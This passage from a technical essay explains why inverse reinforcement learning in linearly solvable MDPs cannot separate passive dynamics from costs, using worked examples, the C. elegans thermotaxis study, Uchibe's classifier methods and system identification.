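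An analyst can even choose the state costs first and then find passive dynamics p that make the observed behaviour optimal. Let u(x) be the average of exp(total state cost) over the paths the demonstrator takes from x to the end, and set p(x'|x) proportional to π(x'|x)u(x'). If the analyst assumes that the park is 3 nats worse than the shop, then u(park) = 20.1 and u(shop) = 1, which gives p(park) = 0.95. This works for any finite costs on a map without loops, but if the map has loops, the costs must be low enough for the average to be finite.

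### A ratio that costs cannot change

Some features of p, including its support, stay the same under every reweighting. If all costs-to-go are finite, every desirability is positive, so the demonstrator sometimes moves to each next state that p allows and never to any other. Unlimited data would therefore show exactly which moves p allows.

Another becomes visible when two places lead to the same destinations. Suppose junctions x and y both lead to a and b. From x, the odds of going to a rather than b are

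π(a|x)/π(b|x) = [p(a|x)/p(b|x)] × [z(a)/z(b)].

The odds from y contain the same factor z(a)/z(b), so dividing one by the other removes it:

[π(a|x)/π(b|x)] / [π(a|y)/π(b|y)] = [p(a|x)/p(b|x)] / [p(a|y)/p(b|y)].

This quantity is an odds ratio. If p(a|x) = 0.8 and p(a|y) = 0.2, the passive odds of going to a rather than the other destination are 4 at x and 1/4 at y, so the ratio is 16. Under uniform passive dynamics, the ratio would be 1. How much a walker values each destination changes how often she goes there, but not the ratio.

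| v(a) − v(b) | Share going to a from x | Share going to a from y | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.39 | 94% | 50% | 16 |
| 0 | 80% | 20% | 16 |
| 1.39 | 50% | 6% | 16 |

This is a case of matrix scaling. *Global Sinkhorn Convergence and Spectral Stability of Matrix Scaling* (2026) notes that multiplying the rows and columns of a table by positive factors preserves this kind of ratio, because each factor appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator. Here the table is p, the column factors are the desirabilities, and the row factors rescale the probabilities to sum to 1.

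An analyst can thus test an assumed p before inferring any costs. Suppose 50 of 100 recorded departures from junction x go to a, compared with 6 of 100 from junction y. The estimated odds ratio is 15.7, with a conventional 95% confidence interval from about 6 to 39, which is enough to reject uniform passive dynamics.

OptV, the fitting method of Dvijotham and Todorov, would not reveal the problem, because it uses only the total departures and arrivals. With uniform p and the behaviour in the last row of the table, it would predict that 28% of walkers go to a from each junction, and would estimate that a is 0.95 nats worse than b. The predicted total arrivals would match the data exactly. The evidence against p is in how departures are paired with arrivals, which affects only the part of the likelihood that OptV leaves out.

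On a dense map, ratios like this reveal most of p. An open 9-by-9 grid on which an agent can move to any neighbouring cell, including diagonally, has 544 possible moves. The probabilities in each of the 81 cells must sum to 1, so p contains 463 free numbers. Behaviour fixes 383 of them through odds ratios and similar products around longer loops. The other 80 stay hidden, one for every cell but one, because multiplying m by a constant changes nothing. The analyst would need exactly those 80 numbers to find the 80 differences in cost-to-go. On a map where routes fork and never rejoin, there are no ratios to check, and behaviour reveals only the support of p.

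Passing the test therefore does not confirm p. If the observed ratio is 1, a uniform p passes, but so does one that assigns probability 0.9 to a from both junctions.

Failing the test does not prove that p is wrong either. The test assumes that walkers at both junctions have the same preferences. If commuters pass through x and shoppers through y, 80% of the commuters and 20% of the shoppers might go to a, which gives a ratio of 16 even with uniform p. The ratio is also 16 if p is uniform but a charge on the road from y to a adds a cost of 2.77 nats. An LMDP has no term for a cost attached to a road rather than a destination, so the analyst has to put it into p, even if the walker simply resents paying.

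Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give a general version of the test for agents that prefer varied actions, a preference equivalent to a KL cost with a uniform default. With |A| actions and |S| states, a reward that depends only on the state can explain the observed behaviour exactly when a system of |A| × |S| linear equations in |S| unknowns has a solution. For many behaviours it has none. If each action's outcome is certain and two states lead to the same two next states, the equations require the odds of choosing one next state over the other to be the same in both, giving an odds ratio of 1. Cao and colleagues suggest a least-squares fit when no exact solution exists. An analyst who thinks the default is non-uniform could revise p instead.

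### Many people with the same passive dynamics

Perhaps more people would help. Suppose Ana and Ben have different costs but share the same p. At junction x, Ana goes to a half the time and Ben 20% of the time. Applying the formula for comparing next states to each of them and subtracting gives

[v_Ben(a) − v_Ben(b)] − [v_Ana(a) − v_Ana(b)] = ln[π_Ana(a|x)/π_Ana(b|x)] − ln[π_Ben(a|x)/π_Ben(b|x)].

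The passive probabilities cancel, and the right-hand side is ln 1 − ln 0.25 = 1.39. Ben's dislike of a relative to b is therefore 1.39 nats greater than Ana's. The table shows how much each of them likes or dislikes a under three different assumptions.

| Passive probability of a | Ana: v(a) − v(b) | Ben: v(a) − v(b) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1.39 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.39 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 2.77 |

Either Ana likes a and Ben doesn't care, or both of them dislike it. State costs have the same ambiguity. A reweighting changes q(x) by ln m(x) − ln E_p[m(x')|x], which is the same for everyone who shares p, so it cancels from the difference between any two people. On a connected map, pooling demonstrators therefore identifies how their costs differ, up to a constant, but not the part of the costs they all share.

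Observing a thousand more walkers would not reveal the common part of their costs, because each walker adds a new set of unknown costs. The extra data would show who minds the unlit river path more than others do, but not whether people in general mind it. Paying people to visit a doesn't help either. The resulting change in odds shows how much money is worth one nat to them, but any reweighting m still fits the choices made before and after the payment. To find the common part, the analyst needs a further assumption or separate data on p.

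### Dividing the common part with priors

Kohjima and colleagues interpret p as the way a person would move if every place interested her equally, which they note nobody can observe. Their method estimates p together with the costs of several demonstrators who share it. To choose among the solutions that fit equally well, it adds a further assumption in the form of Bayesian priors, which state in advance which values are plausible. Each cost-to-go has a bell-shaped prior centred on zero with variance 1/α, and each −ln p(x'|x) has one with variance 1/β. The method also estimates α and β from the data, using weak priors for them. Because the exact calculation is infeasible, it repeatedly improves an approximation, which can settle on a local optimum.

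The priors also decide how to divide the common part. Suppose J places all lead to the same set of destinations, and there are I demonstrators. One destination attracts all of them more than average, in a way that either p or their costs could explain. Neglecting discounting, the most plausible split under the two priors assigns a share

βJ / (αI + βJ)

of this attraction to the costs-to-go and the rest to p. With α = β, three demonstrators and four places, the costs-to-go receive 57%. With thirty demonstrators they receive 12%, even though the additional people provide no information about the common part. Estimating α and β makes the split depend less on the analyst, but the estimates come from the parts of v and p that behaviour does reveal. The method then assumes that the hidden parts are of similar size.

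The first experiment used a grid world with uniform passive dynamics and four demonstrators, each with its own goal. The cost was 0 at the goal and 1 everywhere else. Kohjima and colleagues sampled moves from the optimal behaviour and scored each method by the probability it assigned to new moves. Learning p gave better predictions than fixing it at random values, and the estimates approached the true parameters as the number of recorded moves per cell rose from 5 to 20. The approximation mostly settled within 50 rounds, but α and β took more than 200.

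A random p is a weak baseline. The priors also suited this problem, because they pull all passive probabilities from a state towards equality, and the true ones were equal. Kohjima and colleagues also ran OptV with a uniform p, which matched the true passive dynamics. The grid world therefore could not show whether learning p works better than assuming a uniform p when the true p is not uniform.

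The second experiment used GPS records from real cars, collected from users of a smartphone navigation app in the Minato-Mirai district of Yokohama. Kohjima and colleagues turned the streets into a simplified network and treated drivers at three times of day (late morning, afternoon and early evening) as three demonstrators with the same passive dynamics, p. They fitted the model to five days in April and May 2015 and tested it on 2 May. OptV with uniform p did about as well as the new method with p fixed at random values. Learning p gave better predictions than either.

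This is good evidence that the drivers' passive dynamics, as the model defines them, were not uniform. But it doesn't show whether the method divided the common part correctly, because every reweighting gives the same predictions. Kohjima and colleagues also found low costs-to-go near attractive locations, as expected. However, if the attraction was common to all three times of day, a p that favours moves towards those locations would fit equally well. And if congestion changes which turnings are easiest between morning and evening, the three groups don't share p.

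Another way to choose among solutions is by convention. In a model with a preference for varied actions, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, pick the reward that satisfies a least-squares criterion. They state that this selects one of the compatible rewards and does not remove the ambiguity. Dong and Wang (2024), in *Towards Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer transition probabilities as well as rewards, and suggest a penalty that favours rewards with many zeros. In an LMDP with unrestricted p, such a penalty would choose the solution in which every cost is zero. The penalty can help only if the analyst has already ruled out the passive dynamics that go with that solution, and Dong and Wang do limit some of their unknowns to given sets.

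### Preferences and irrationality

The trade between p and the costs is a special case of a more general difficulty. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward and a planner, a rule that turns rewards into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. They show that every reward is compatible with every behaviour, given a suitable planner. In one of their examples, the reward is zero and the planner produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward. This corresponds to zero costs with p = π. Another example reverses the signs of both the reward and the planner, much as m = z² reverses the walker's preferences.

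Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the true explanation is no simpler than these, when simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program. In Kohjima and colleagues' grid world, a short program can generate a demonstrator's behaviour from uniform passive dynamics and a single goal. A few more instructions relabel that behaviour as p and set the costs to zero, so the zero-cost explanation is almost as simple as the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann expect realistic accounts of human biases to be far more complicated than such shortcuts. They conclude that the analyst needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as reasonable behaviour, which observation alone cannot provide. A choice of p is one such assumption, since it determines which part of a person's behaviour reflects what she wants.

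Whether the ambiguity matters depends on how the result is used. In an LMDP, behaviour alone determines how much worse off the demonstrator would be if she behaved differently. The rewritten Bellman equation from the first section shows that using other dynamics ρ at a state, and acting optimally afterwards, adds exactly KL(ρ‖π) to her total cost. Over a whole journey, the extra cost is the expected sum of these divergences, which does not involve p. If the walker always went to the shop, she would be ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats worse off, whichever p is right. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) proves a related result that, in its setting, behaviour determines the difference in value between any two policies under the same transition probabilities and discount factor, even though it does not determine the reward.

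But a taxi driver who offers the walker a lift removes the control cost. He needs to know where she would rather be, and she could prefer the shop by 1.39 nats, prefer the park by 1.39 nats, or prefer neither. Armstrong and Mindermann show how badly a helper can do without assumptions about the planner. For any policy the helper follows, some reward compatible with the observed behaviour makes its regret (the shortfall from the best possible result) at least half of the largest regret any policy could have.

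### What a second environment adds

Armstrong and Mindermann warn that watching someone in many environments may not be enough to separate their preferences from their biases. Separation is more likely to succeed with an LMDP because its planner has a fixed form, and the analyst can also assume that the default policy stays the same when the environment changes.

Suppose the walker's default concerns turnings rather than places, and she turns left with an unknown default probability μ. At first, left leads to the park and right to the shop, and she goes to the park 50% of the time. Then a diversion swaps the destinations, and she goes to the park only 5.9% of the time. The two log odds of going to the park are

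ln[μ/(1 − μ)] − [v(park) − v(shop)] = 0

before the swap, and

−ln[μ/(1 − μ)] − [v(park) − v(shop)] = −2.77

after it. Adding the equations shows that the park is 1.39 nats worse than the shop, and subtracting them gives μ = 0.8. No prior is necessary.

A theorem by Cao and colleagues extends this to longer problems. If the reward can take any value for each state and action, behaviour in a single environment is compatible with every possible value function. Observing agents with the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, determines the reward up to a constant. A KL agent with default μ(a|x) and state cost q(x) behaves like one of the agents in the theorem with reward −q(x) + ln μ(a|x), so two such environments can identify this sum up to a constant. Since μ sums to 1 over the actions, adding up exp(reward) over the actions at x gives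 exp(−q(x)). The analyst can therefore recover μ exactly and the state costs up to a constant. If the KL agent's costs could also depend on the action, the analyst could not separate them from μ, because ln μ(a|x) could be part of the cost.

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns Cao and colleagues' condition on how different the environments must be into a check that a computer can perform. A matrix built from the two sets of transition probabilities and discount factors must have rank 2|S| − 1. The paper also shows that no number of environments is enough if the state includes something that changes regardless of what the demonstrator does, such as the weather. A cyclist's choice of turns cannot show how much she minds rain as such, because no turn stops it. This ambiguity adds the same amount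 to every action's reward, so it affects q but not μ.

Barely meeting the condition does not help much with real data. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with two states and two demonstrators whose actions have almost no effect on which state comes next. Both demonstrators are nearly optimal under a wrong reward, but an agent that optimises this reward under new transition probabilities falls about 4.8 units short of the best possible result.

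To use differences in discounting instead, we need to know how each demonstrator discounts. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024), wrong discount factors can exclude the true reward from the solutions, though a more varied group of demonstrators makes it easier to infer both the reward and the discount factors. The usual theory also assumes that each step of delay shrinks a reward by the same factor. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) cite extensive behavioural research suggesting that people discount hyperbolically, and work out what behaviour can reveal about such agents.

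The swap can mislead an analyst who is wrong about the walker's default or her beliefs. If her default is a habit of going to the park, rather than of turning left, the diversion leaves p unchanged, and she keeps going to the park half the time. An analyst who assumes that the default follows the turning would conclude that she has no default and no preference. The analyst would reach the same conclusion if the walker had not noticed the diversion and kept turning left half the time. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour (2025)* extends the study of what behaviour leaves undetermined beyond rewards to an agent's model of the world, which for the walker includes her belief about where each turning leads.

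## Estimating passive dynamics from models and separate data

The walker's diversion revealed her default without any prior, but most demonstrators act in only one environment. The analyst must then get the passive dynamics p from another source, such as a formula, a recording of uncontrolled behaviour or a fitted model of a machine. Any of these fixes the split between p and the costs, but p may not describe what this demonstrator would do if no place were better than another. For example, a formula for a rolling bicycle and a recording of random turns give different passive dynamics for the commuter, even though both are independent of the commuter's choices.

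### Worms on a temperature gradient

The roundworm *C. elegans* heads for a temperature where it has lived with plenty of food and avoids one where it has starved. Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018), in *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, used an LMDP to find out how the worms do this. They kept worms at 20 °C and then put 80 to 150 of them at a time on an agar plate that was warmer at one end. Each plate covered 14–20, 17–23 or 20–26 °C, and a camera tracked the worms for an hour.

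A worm cannot know where it is on the plate, but it has neurons that respond to changes in temperature. The state therefore consists of the temperature T and its rate of change, D. For the passive dynamics, Yamaguchi and colleagues assumed that a worm keeps moving as before, with some noise:

p(T', D' | T, D) = N(T' | T + DΔt, σ_T) · N(D' | D, σ_D),

where N(y | m, σ) is a bell curve for y centred on m, σ sets its width, and Δt is the time between observations.

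They divided the possible values of T and D into a grid and estimated a cost-to-go for each cell with OptV. Because some cells had little data, they penalised the squared difference in cost-to-go between neighbouring cells, reasoning that worms act similarly in similar states. On artificial data with a known answer, this penalty reduced the squared error of the recovered behaviour by 88%.

For fed worms, desirability was highest at a constant 20 °C, where two bands of high desirability crossed. Along the diagonal band, rising temperatures were desirable in the cold and falling temperatures in the warm, which Yamaguchi and colleagues call directed migration. Along the horizontal band, a constant temperature was desirable even away from 20 °C. They call this isothermal migration, and it fits the older observation that worms follow lines of equal temperature. For starved worms, the horizontal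 band remained but the diagonal one disappeared, and 20 °C was less desirable than the temperatures around it.

Yamaguchi and colleagues checked the results for fed worms in four ways. A model that included D predicted new movements better than one with temperature alone (p = 0.0002). Simulated worms that followed the inferred strategy gathered near 20 °C. Both bands were stronger than in 1,000 shuffled versions of the temperature records (p < 0.001 for each). Both bands also appeared in a strain lacking a type of neuron not needed for this behaviour.

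None of these checks varied the form of p. Yamaguchi and colleagues say that the distribution can be chosen arbitrarily, but they report results for only one form. They chose its two widths by cross-validation. They split the worm data into nine parts, fitted the costs-to-go to eight of them, scored the predictions on the ninth, and repeated the process for each part. They kept the widths and smoothness penalty with the best average score, so the passive dynamics came partly from a formula and partly from the demonstrations.

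Cross-validation is a reasonable way to set the widths. Over short steps, control shifts the average of a movement but hardly changes its spread, as with the trolley, so the spread of the worms' observed movements is close to the passive one. But cross-validation can't show whether the passive average is right, and there is reason to doubt it here. A worm heading straight up the gradient is already warming as fast as it can at its current speed, so any turn reduces D. If its heading wanders at random, D will therefore tend to fall back towards zero even if the worm ignores temperature.

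Suppose that an indifferent worm's D shrinks by 10% per step on average, with Gaussian noise. An analyst who assumes that D persists can fit the behaviour perfectly by adding a spurious cost-to-go that grows with D². When D is two standard deviations from zero, this cost-to-go is 1.05 nats, so the state appears 35% as desirable as one with an unchanging temperature. On a plot of desirability with D on the vertical axis, this would appear as a horizontal band.

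Some of the isothermal migration could therefore come from the choice of p, though probably not all of it. Its band was stronger in the real records than in the shuffled ones, which preserved the average tendency of D to return to zero. Worms without the temperature-sensing AFD neurons also showed no structure that depended on D, although their headings presumably wander too. The diagonal band is safer evidence of a preference, because fed worms had it and starved worms did not, and differences between demonstrators who share p do not depend on p. This argument would fail if starvation changed how worms move when they are indifferent.

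Yamaguchi and colleagues compare persistent movement to inertia, which suggests the physical meaning of "passive". But friction stops a worm this small almost as soon as its muscles stop working, so physics alone would leave it in place, at a constant temperature. Continuing to crawl in the same direction takes muscular work, so their p is closer to a habit. One could measure indifference more directly by filming worms on a plate with a uniform temperature, where they have no thermal reason to turn, and calculating the temperatures they would have encountered on the gradient.

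### Comparing demonstrations with a recorded baseline

An analyst with such a recording does not have to turn it into a formula for p. Uchibe (2017), in *Model-Free Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Logistic Regression*, infers rewards by training a program to tell demonstrated moves from baseline moves. He works with rewards rather than costs, so in his notation q(x) is the reward for being in x and V(x) is the expected total of future rewards minus control costs. The baseline dynamics are b(y|x), γ is the discount factor, and β is the inverse of the temperature λ that multiplies the control cost. The optimal dynamics again reweight the baseline by the value of each next state, and the Bellman equation supplies the normalising factor:

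π(y|x) = b(y|x) exp(βγV(y)) / exp(β[V(x) − q(x)]).

Taking logarithms gives

(1/β) ln[π(y|x)/b(y|x)] = q(x) + γV(y) − V(x).

With no discounting and β = 1, this is the earlier log-ratio formula with the signs of q and V reversed. Discounting makes the Bellman equation nonlinear in the desirability, but the relation above still holds.

The left-hand side depends only on the ratio of π to b, which is often easier to estimate than either one separately. If an analyst mixes equal numbers of demonstrated and baseline moves, the odds that a move from x to y came from the demonstrator are π(x, y)/b(x, y), where π(x, y) and b(x, y) are the demonstrator's and baseline's probabilities of being in x and then moving to y. Logistic regression, a standard method for classifying items into two groups, estimates the logarithm of these odds.

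Uchibe uses two classifiers. The first takes only the state x and estimates ln[π(x)/b(x)], the log ratio of how often the demonstrator and the baseline visit x. The second takes both x and the next state y, and its log odds are the first classifier's estimate plus βq(x) + γβV(y) − βV(x), where neural networks represent βq and βV. Training the second classifier therefore yields the rewards and values directly, up to the unknown scale β and a constant.

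In the junction example, the analyst has 100 of the walker's walks, 50 to each destination, and 100 baseline walks, 80 to the park and 20 to the shop. In the combined data, the odds that a walk to the shop is hers are 50 to 20, or 2.5, and the odds that a walk to the park is hers are 50 to 80, or 0.625. The logarithms of these odds differ by 1.39 nats, the same preference for the shop as before. The standard error would be 0.20 nats if p were known exactly, but estimating p from the baseline sample raises it to 0.32. The largest contribution comes from having only 20 baseline walks to the shop.

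### Random actions from human positions

Uchibe tested the method on six Atari games, including Pong and Space Invaders. Three people supplied 1.5 million frames of play. A program that pressed buttons at random made a poor baseline because its games ended too early. Uchibe instead started from every state the players had visited, took one random action and recorded the next state. Both datasets then had the same starting states, so π(x) = b(x) and the first classifier was unnecessary.

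This procedure needs a simulator that can return to any earlier state. The player took only one action at each point in the original game, so to find out where another action would have led, the program has to restore that exact position, including the ball, the opponents and the score. Nobody can do this for a driver at a junction, because the traffic has changed by the time a second car arrives. Uchibe acknowledges that this kind of sampling is not always possible in the real world.

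The baseline is random choice, but most players who stopped caring about the score would probably put the controller down. If a game has six actions, including doing nothing, and each leads to a different next state, a player who reliably does nothing has the same control cost as one who reliably takes any other action, ln 6 = 1.79 nats per step. Using "do nothing" as the baseline would be worse. In a deterministic game, each state would then have only one passive next state, and pressing a button that led to any other state would have an infinite control cost. Random choice avoids this because it can lead to every next state the player could have reached.

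Uchibe used the inferred rewards to train new game-playing programs instead of comparing them with the games' own scoring, since many rewards can explain the same play. In all six games, training was most successful when the program started from the inferred values and then learned from the real score. Programs trained only on the inferred reward ended with lower scores than programs trained on the real one. In two games, though, they slightly outscored the humans when they also started from the inferred values. These results are good evidence that the classifier extracts useful information from human play. They don't show that random choice was the right baseline for the human players, because a reward can speed up learning even if it misrepresents what those players wanted.

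For the board game Reversi, the baseline was 100,000 moves from games between two random players, and the demonstrations were moves by the winners of games among three programs. Skilled players reach positions that random players rarely reach, so this time the first classifier was needed. Estimating the reward took 4.5 hours, compared with 38.5 hours for a maximum entropy method that repeatedly solved the game. Uchibe says a major limitation is that the estimates "severely depend on the choice of the baseline dataset".

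He proposed generating the baseline during learning, and Uchibe and Doya (2021) did so in *Forward and inverse reinforcement learning sharing network weights and hyperparameters*. In one experiment, seven people tried to swing up a pole and balance it by moving its base, each in 15 trials with a 73 cm pole and 15 with a 29 cm pole. The recordings contained positions and speeds but not the forces people applied. For the baseline, Uchibe and Doya used the movements of a program that was learning to imitate these people in a simulation of the task. After each round of learning, they added the program's new movements to the baseline.

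The program's behaviour is an attempt to copy the demonstrator, so it is not passive in any of the earlier senses. If the program copied the demonstrator perfectly and the classifier received only the program's latest movements, the log ratio would be zero everywhere, and a zero reward would fit. In practice, the classifier also received movements from earlier rounds, so the inferred reward depends partly on the mistakes the program made while learning.

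The method predicted people's unseen movements better than the alternatives that Uchibe and Doya tested. It also suggested that the most successful participant had similar rewards for both poles, while another participant's rewards differed between them. This account of what people want when they balance a pole would be stronger with a fixed baseline. Uchibe and Doya recorded neither the pole falling while its base stayed still, which would measure passive dynamics in the physical sense, nor random hand movements, which would measure them in the sense of random choice.

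### Learning how a machine moves

Engineers often use system identification, fitting equations of motion to records of states and controls. Kinjo, Uchibe and Doya (2013), in *Evaluation of linearly solvable Markov decision process with dynamic model learning*, applied it to LMDPs. They used least squares to fit the change in state at each step as a weighted sum of functions of the state and the control. Setting the control to zero in the fitted equation gives the average passive movement, in the physical sense of "passive", and the machine never has to run without control during the recording.

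In a simulated task, a model fitted to 1,000 recorded moves of a pole was used to swing the pole upright. Even a linear approximation to the pole's nonlinear dynamics solved the task, though at a higher total cost. In another task, a wheeled robot had to approach a battery pack visible to its camera. When the state cost was quadratic, the LMDP controller with a linear model did as well as the standard optimal controller for such problems.

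These results are about control, where a machine can correct its model's errors as it goes, but an analyst who infers costs from behaviour cannot. With Kinjo and colleagues' physical constants, gravity gives a horizontal pole an angular acceleration of 9.8 radians per second squared. If the data cover all angles evenly, the best linear fit of acceleration to angle predicts only 4.7. Even if nobody touched the pole, the remaining 5.1 would look like a push.

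The apparent control cost of this imaginary push depends on the noise scale. Kinjo and colleagues set that scale by hand because it can also control how much the machine explores. The push would have a control cost of 0.8 nats per second with their value of 4, and 13.1 with a value of 1. For inference, estimating the noise from the scatter around the fitted movement would be better.

An analyst who knows what each action does can also estimate passive movements from recordings of skilled behaviour. Nishi, James and colleagues (2017), in *Actor-Critic for Linearly-Solvable Continuous MDP with Partially Known Dynamics*, used video records of 637 cars merging onto a motorway. They subtracted the effect of each driver's acceleration from the car's next recorded state to estimate what would have happened if the driver had not accelerated. A controller trained on these estimates merged successfully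 in 93% of the recorded situations.

Subtracting the merging car's acceleration works well for the car itself, but it does not remove other drivers' responses to that car. If the car behind slows down because the merging driver is edging across, the estimated passive dynamics will include a gap that opens without any action by the merging driver. Someone who used these dynamics to infer costs would then attribute the gap to chance, even though the driver's actions helped create it.

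Li and Schrater, in *Efficient Learning in Linearly Solvable MDP Models*, measure random choice instead. They average the transition probabilities of all available actions,

p(x'|x) = (1/n) Σ P(x'|x, a),

where n is the number of actions. Their program learns P(x'|x, a) by trying actions in a grid world and counting the results, starting from a prior belief about each probability. Any randomness in the actions' effects becomes part of p, so an analyst who used this p would treat it as controllable, as in the lottery. Li and Schrater did not have that problem because they knew the rewards and had their program choose among the real actions.

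### Reading the baseline off the costs

If an experimenter can measure what behaviour costs, the KL formula can be turned round to find p. Burdelis (2013), in *Temporal Difference Approach in Linearly Solvable Markov Decision Processes*, has an agent follow several known sets of next-state probabilities from the same state and records the immediate cost of each. For a set u and a measured cost ℓ, the LMDP cost formula gives

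Σ u(x'|x) [q(x) − ln p(x'|x)] = ℓ − Σ u(x'|x) ln u(x'|x).

The quantities in square brackets are the unknowns Todorov solves for when he embeds an ordinary MDP. Burdelis needs one measurement for each possible next state, and requiring p to sum to 1 gives the remaining equation.

Suppose we could measure the walker's cost at the junction in nats, and found it to be 0.22 when she goes to the park and the shop equally often and 0.83 when she goes to the shop 80% of the time. Solving for the state cost minus the log passive probability of each destination then gives 0.22 for the park and 1.61 for the shop. Since exp(−0.22) and exp(−1.61) are 0.8 and 0.2, which sum to 1, the state cost is zero and these are the passive probabilities.

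In simulations on a 10-by-10 grid, Burdelis recovered the passive dynamics to within numerical precision. These dynamics were non-uniform, with an agent that kept going in the same direction with probability 0.9 and bounced off walls or slid along them. He had to make the measured behaviours different enough from one another. If the walker's second set of choices had been 55% shop instead of 80%, an error of 0.05 nats in one measurement would have shifted the logarithm of the passive odds by one nat.

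This method comes the closest to the model's definition of p, since it finds the behaviour that has no control cost. It is also the hardest to use with people. We can read a simulated robot's immediate cost from the simulation, but no instrument measures a pedestrian's immediate cost in nats. Asking someone to visit the shop on exactly 80% of days may also add effort, because following the instruction can itself be tiring.

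### Moves missing from the records

A possible move can be missing from the baseline data. A move with a passive probability of 0.01 has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 baseline moves from the same state, and seeing it ten times would take about 1,000 such moves on average. The methods treat these missing moves very differently.

| Source of p | What it requires | Passive probability of a missing move |
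|---|---|---|
| Formula with Gaussian noise | An assumed average movement and the noise widths | Falls as exp(−n²/2) at n standard deviations |
| Baseline counts | Many baseline moves from each state | Zero |
| Classifier (estimates only the ratio π/b) | Baseline and demonstrated moves from overlapping states | Depends on how the networks extrapolate |
| System identification | States, controls and next states | Depends on the fitted average and the noise |
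| Average over actions | Trials of every action and a prior | Depends on the prior |
| Measured costs | Costs of several known behaviours | Follows from the costs, if the analyst lists the move as possible |

Suppose a state has four possible next states, and 100 recorded baseline moves from it reach only three of them. Raw counts give the fourth a probability of zero. A common choice of prior adds one imaginary observation of each next state, which gives the fourth a probability of 1/104, so always going there has a control cost of 4.64 nats. Adding a tenth of an observation instead raises the cost to 6.91 nats. If the baseline is a uniformly random choice among four actions that each reliably lead to a different next state, the analyst can calculate the probability as 1/4 without any records, and the cost is 1.39 nats.

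A Gaussian formula makes large jumps almost impossible, though their probability is never exactly zero. A change five standard deviations from the average has about four millionths of the probability density at the centre. This matters for worms, which alternate between long runs and occasional sharp turns. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that their method captured the strategy for gentle turns but not sharp ones, and they attribute this to the small number of data points recorded during sharp turns. More data might not be enough, because if an indifferent worm sometimes turns sharply, p needs to allow for that. Otherwise, those turns will be wrongly attributed to strong preferences.

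Data cleaning can also create gaps. Kinjo and colleagues discarded records in which their robot lost sight of the battery or its neck reached the limit of its movement. This is sensible when fitting a model of normal motion, but the fitted passive dynamics are then extrapolations in the states where the robot behaves differently.

### Fixing a reward instead of a baseline

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) describes a method that needs no baseline data. Its classifier estimates the policy π(a|s) by predicting the demonstrator's next action from her current state. The reward r(s, a) can depend on both state and action. One reward that fits the policy is ln π(a|s), with the value of future states set to zero. This is the counterpart of the zero-cost solution.

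To choose a different one, the analyst fixes an average reward in each state:

Σ μ(a|s) r(s, a) = g(s).

Here μ is a set of weights chosen by the analyst, and g is a known number for each state. Regression then estimates a function Q that satisfies

Q(s, a) = ln π(a|s) − g(s) + γ E[ Σ μ(a'|s') Q(s', a') ],

and the reward is r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ μ(a'|s) Q(s, a') + g(s).

Putting all the weight on one action, such as doing nothing, gives the anchor assumption that economists use. The analyst can also fix the plain average over all actions or use outcome data. For example, a hospital might have separate records of patients' conditions and outcomes under the same doctors. If the recorded outcome is what the doctors were trying to improve, its average in each state gives g.

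A default policy determines how the rewards of different actions in the same state compare, leaving one unknown cost per state. An anchor fixes only one number per state, so the comparisons between actions have to be estimated from the data. Using an anchor therefore requires a weaker assumption about the demonstrator, but the analyst must record actions as well as states, and every action must sometimes occur. An older anchor-based method becomes unreliable when the anchor action is rare. The 2025 method was more stable, and in a test with 20 actions it did even better with separate outcome data.

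If the analyst treats the commuter's choice at the fork as a single decision and sets the main road's reward to zero, the river path's reward is −0.41, the random-choice baseline's figure with the sign reversed. Anchoring one reward this way, like using that baseline, doesn't separate what she wants from what she finds easy.

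## How wrong passive dynamics change the inferred costs

None of these methods guarantees the right passive dynamics, and a mistake can reverse the inferred preference. Suppose an analyst assumes that the passive probability of going to the park is 0.8 for the walker who went to the park and the shop equally often. The analyst would infer that she prefers the shop by 1.39 nats. An analyst who assumes 0.5 would infer that she is indifferent, and one who assumes 0.2 would infer that she prefers the park by 1.39 nats.

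Write p̂ for the passive dynamics that the analyst assumes. For a single choice, the formula for comparing next states gives

error in v(park) − v(shop) = ln[p̂(park)/p̂(shop)] − ln[p(park)/p(shop)].

The error depends only on the assumed and true passive odds, so it is equally large for walkers with strong and weak preferences.

### Habits and obstacles that look like preferences

On a larger map, p̂ can be wrong and still reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour exactly if it differs from p by a state reweighting m. By the earlier formula for reweighting, the inferred costs are then

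q̂(x) = q(x) + ln m(x) − ln E_p[m(x')|x]

at non-terminal states and q(x) + ln m(x) at terminal ones. Where m is high, the analyst overestimates how readily the demonstrator drifts into a place, so the place looks worse to her than it is.

Suppose a wheelchair user rarely enters a library because there are steps at the door. If the analyst takes p from people who can climb steps, and this overstates her passive odds of going in by a factor of 20, the analyst will overestimate the library's cost to her by ln 20 = 3.00 nats. The analyst would report that she dislikes libraries, when she might be the person who would benefit most from a ramp. Habits cause the opposite error. If someone's routine makes a café four times as likely as the analyst assumes, relative to the alternatives, the analyst will underestimate its cost by ln 4 = 1.39 nats.

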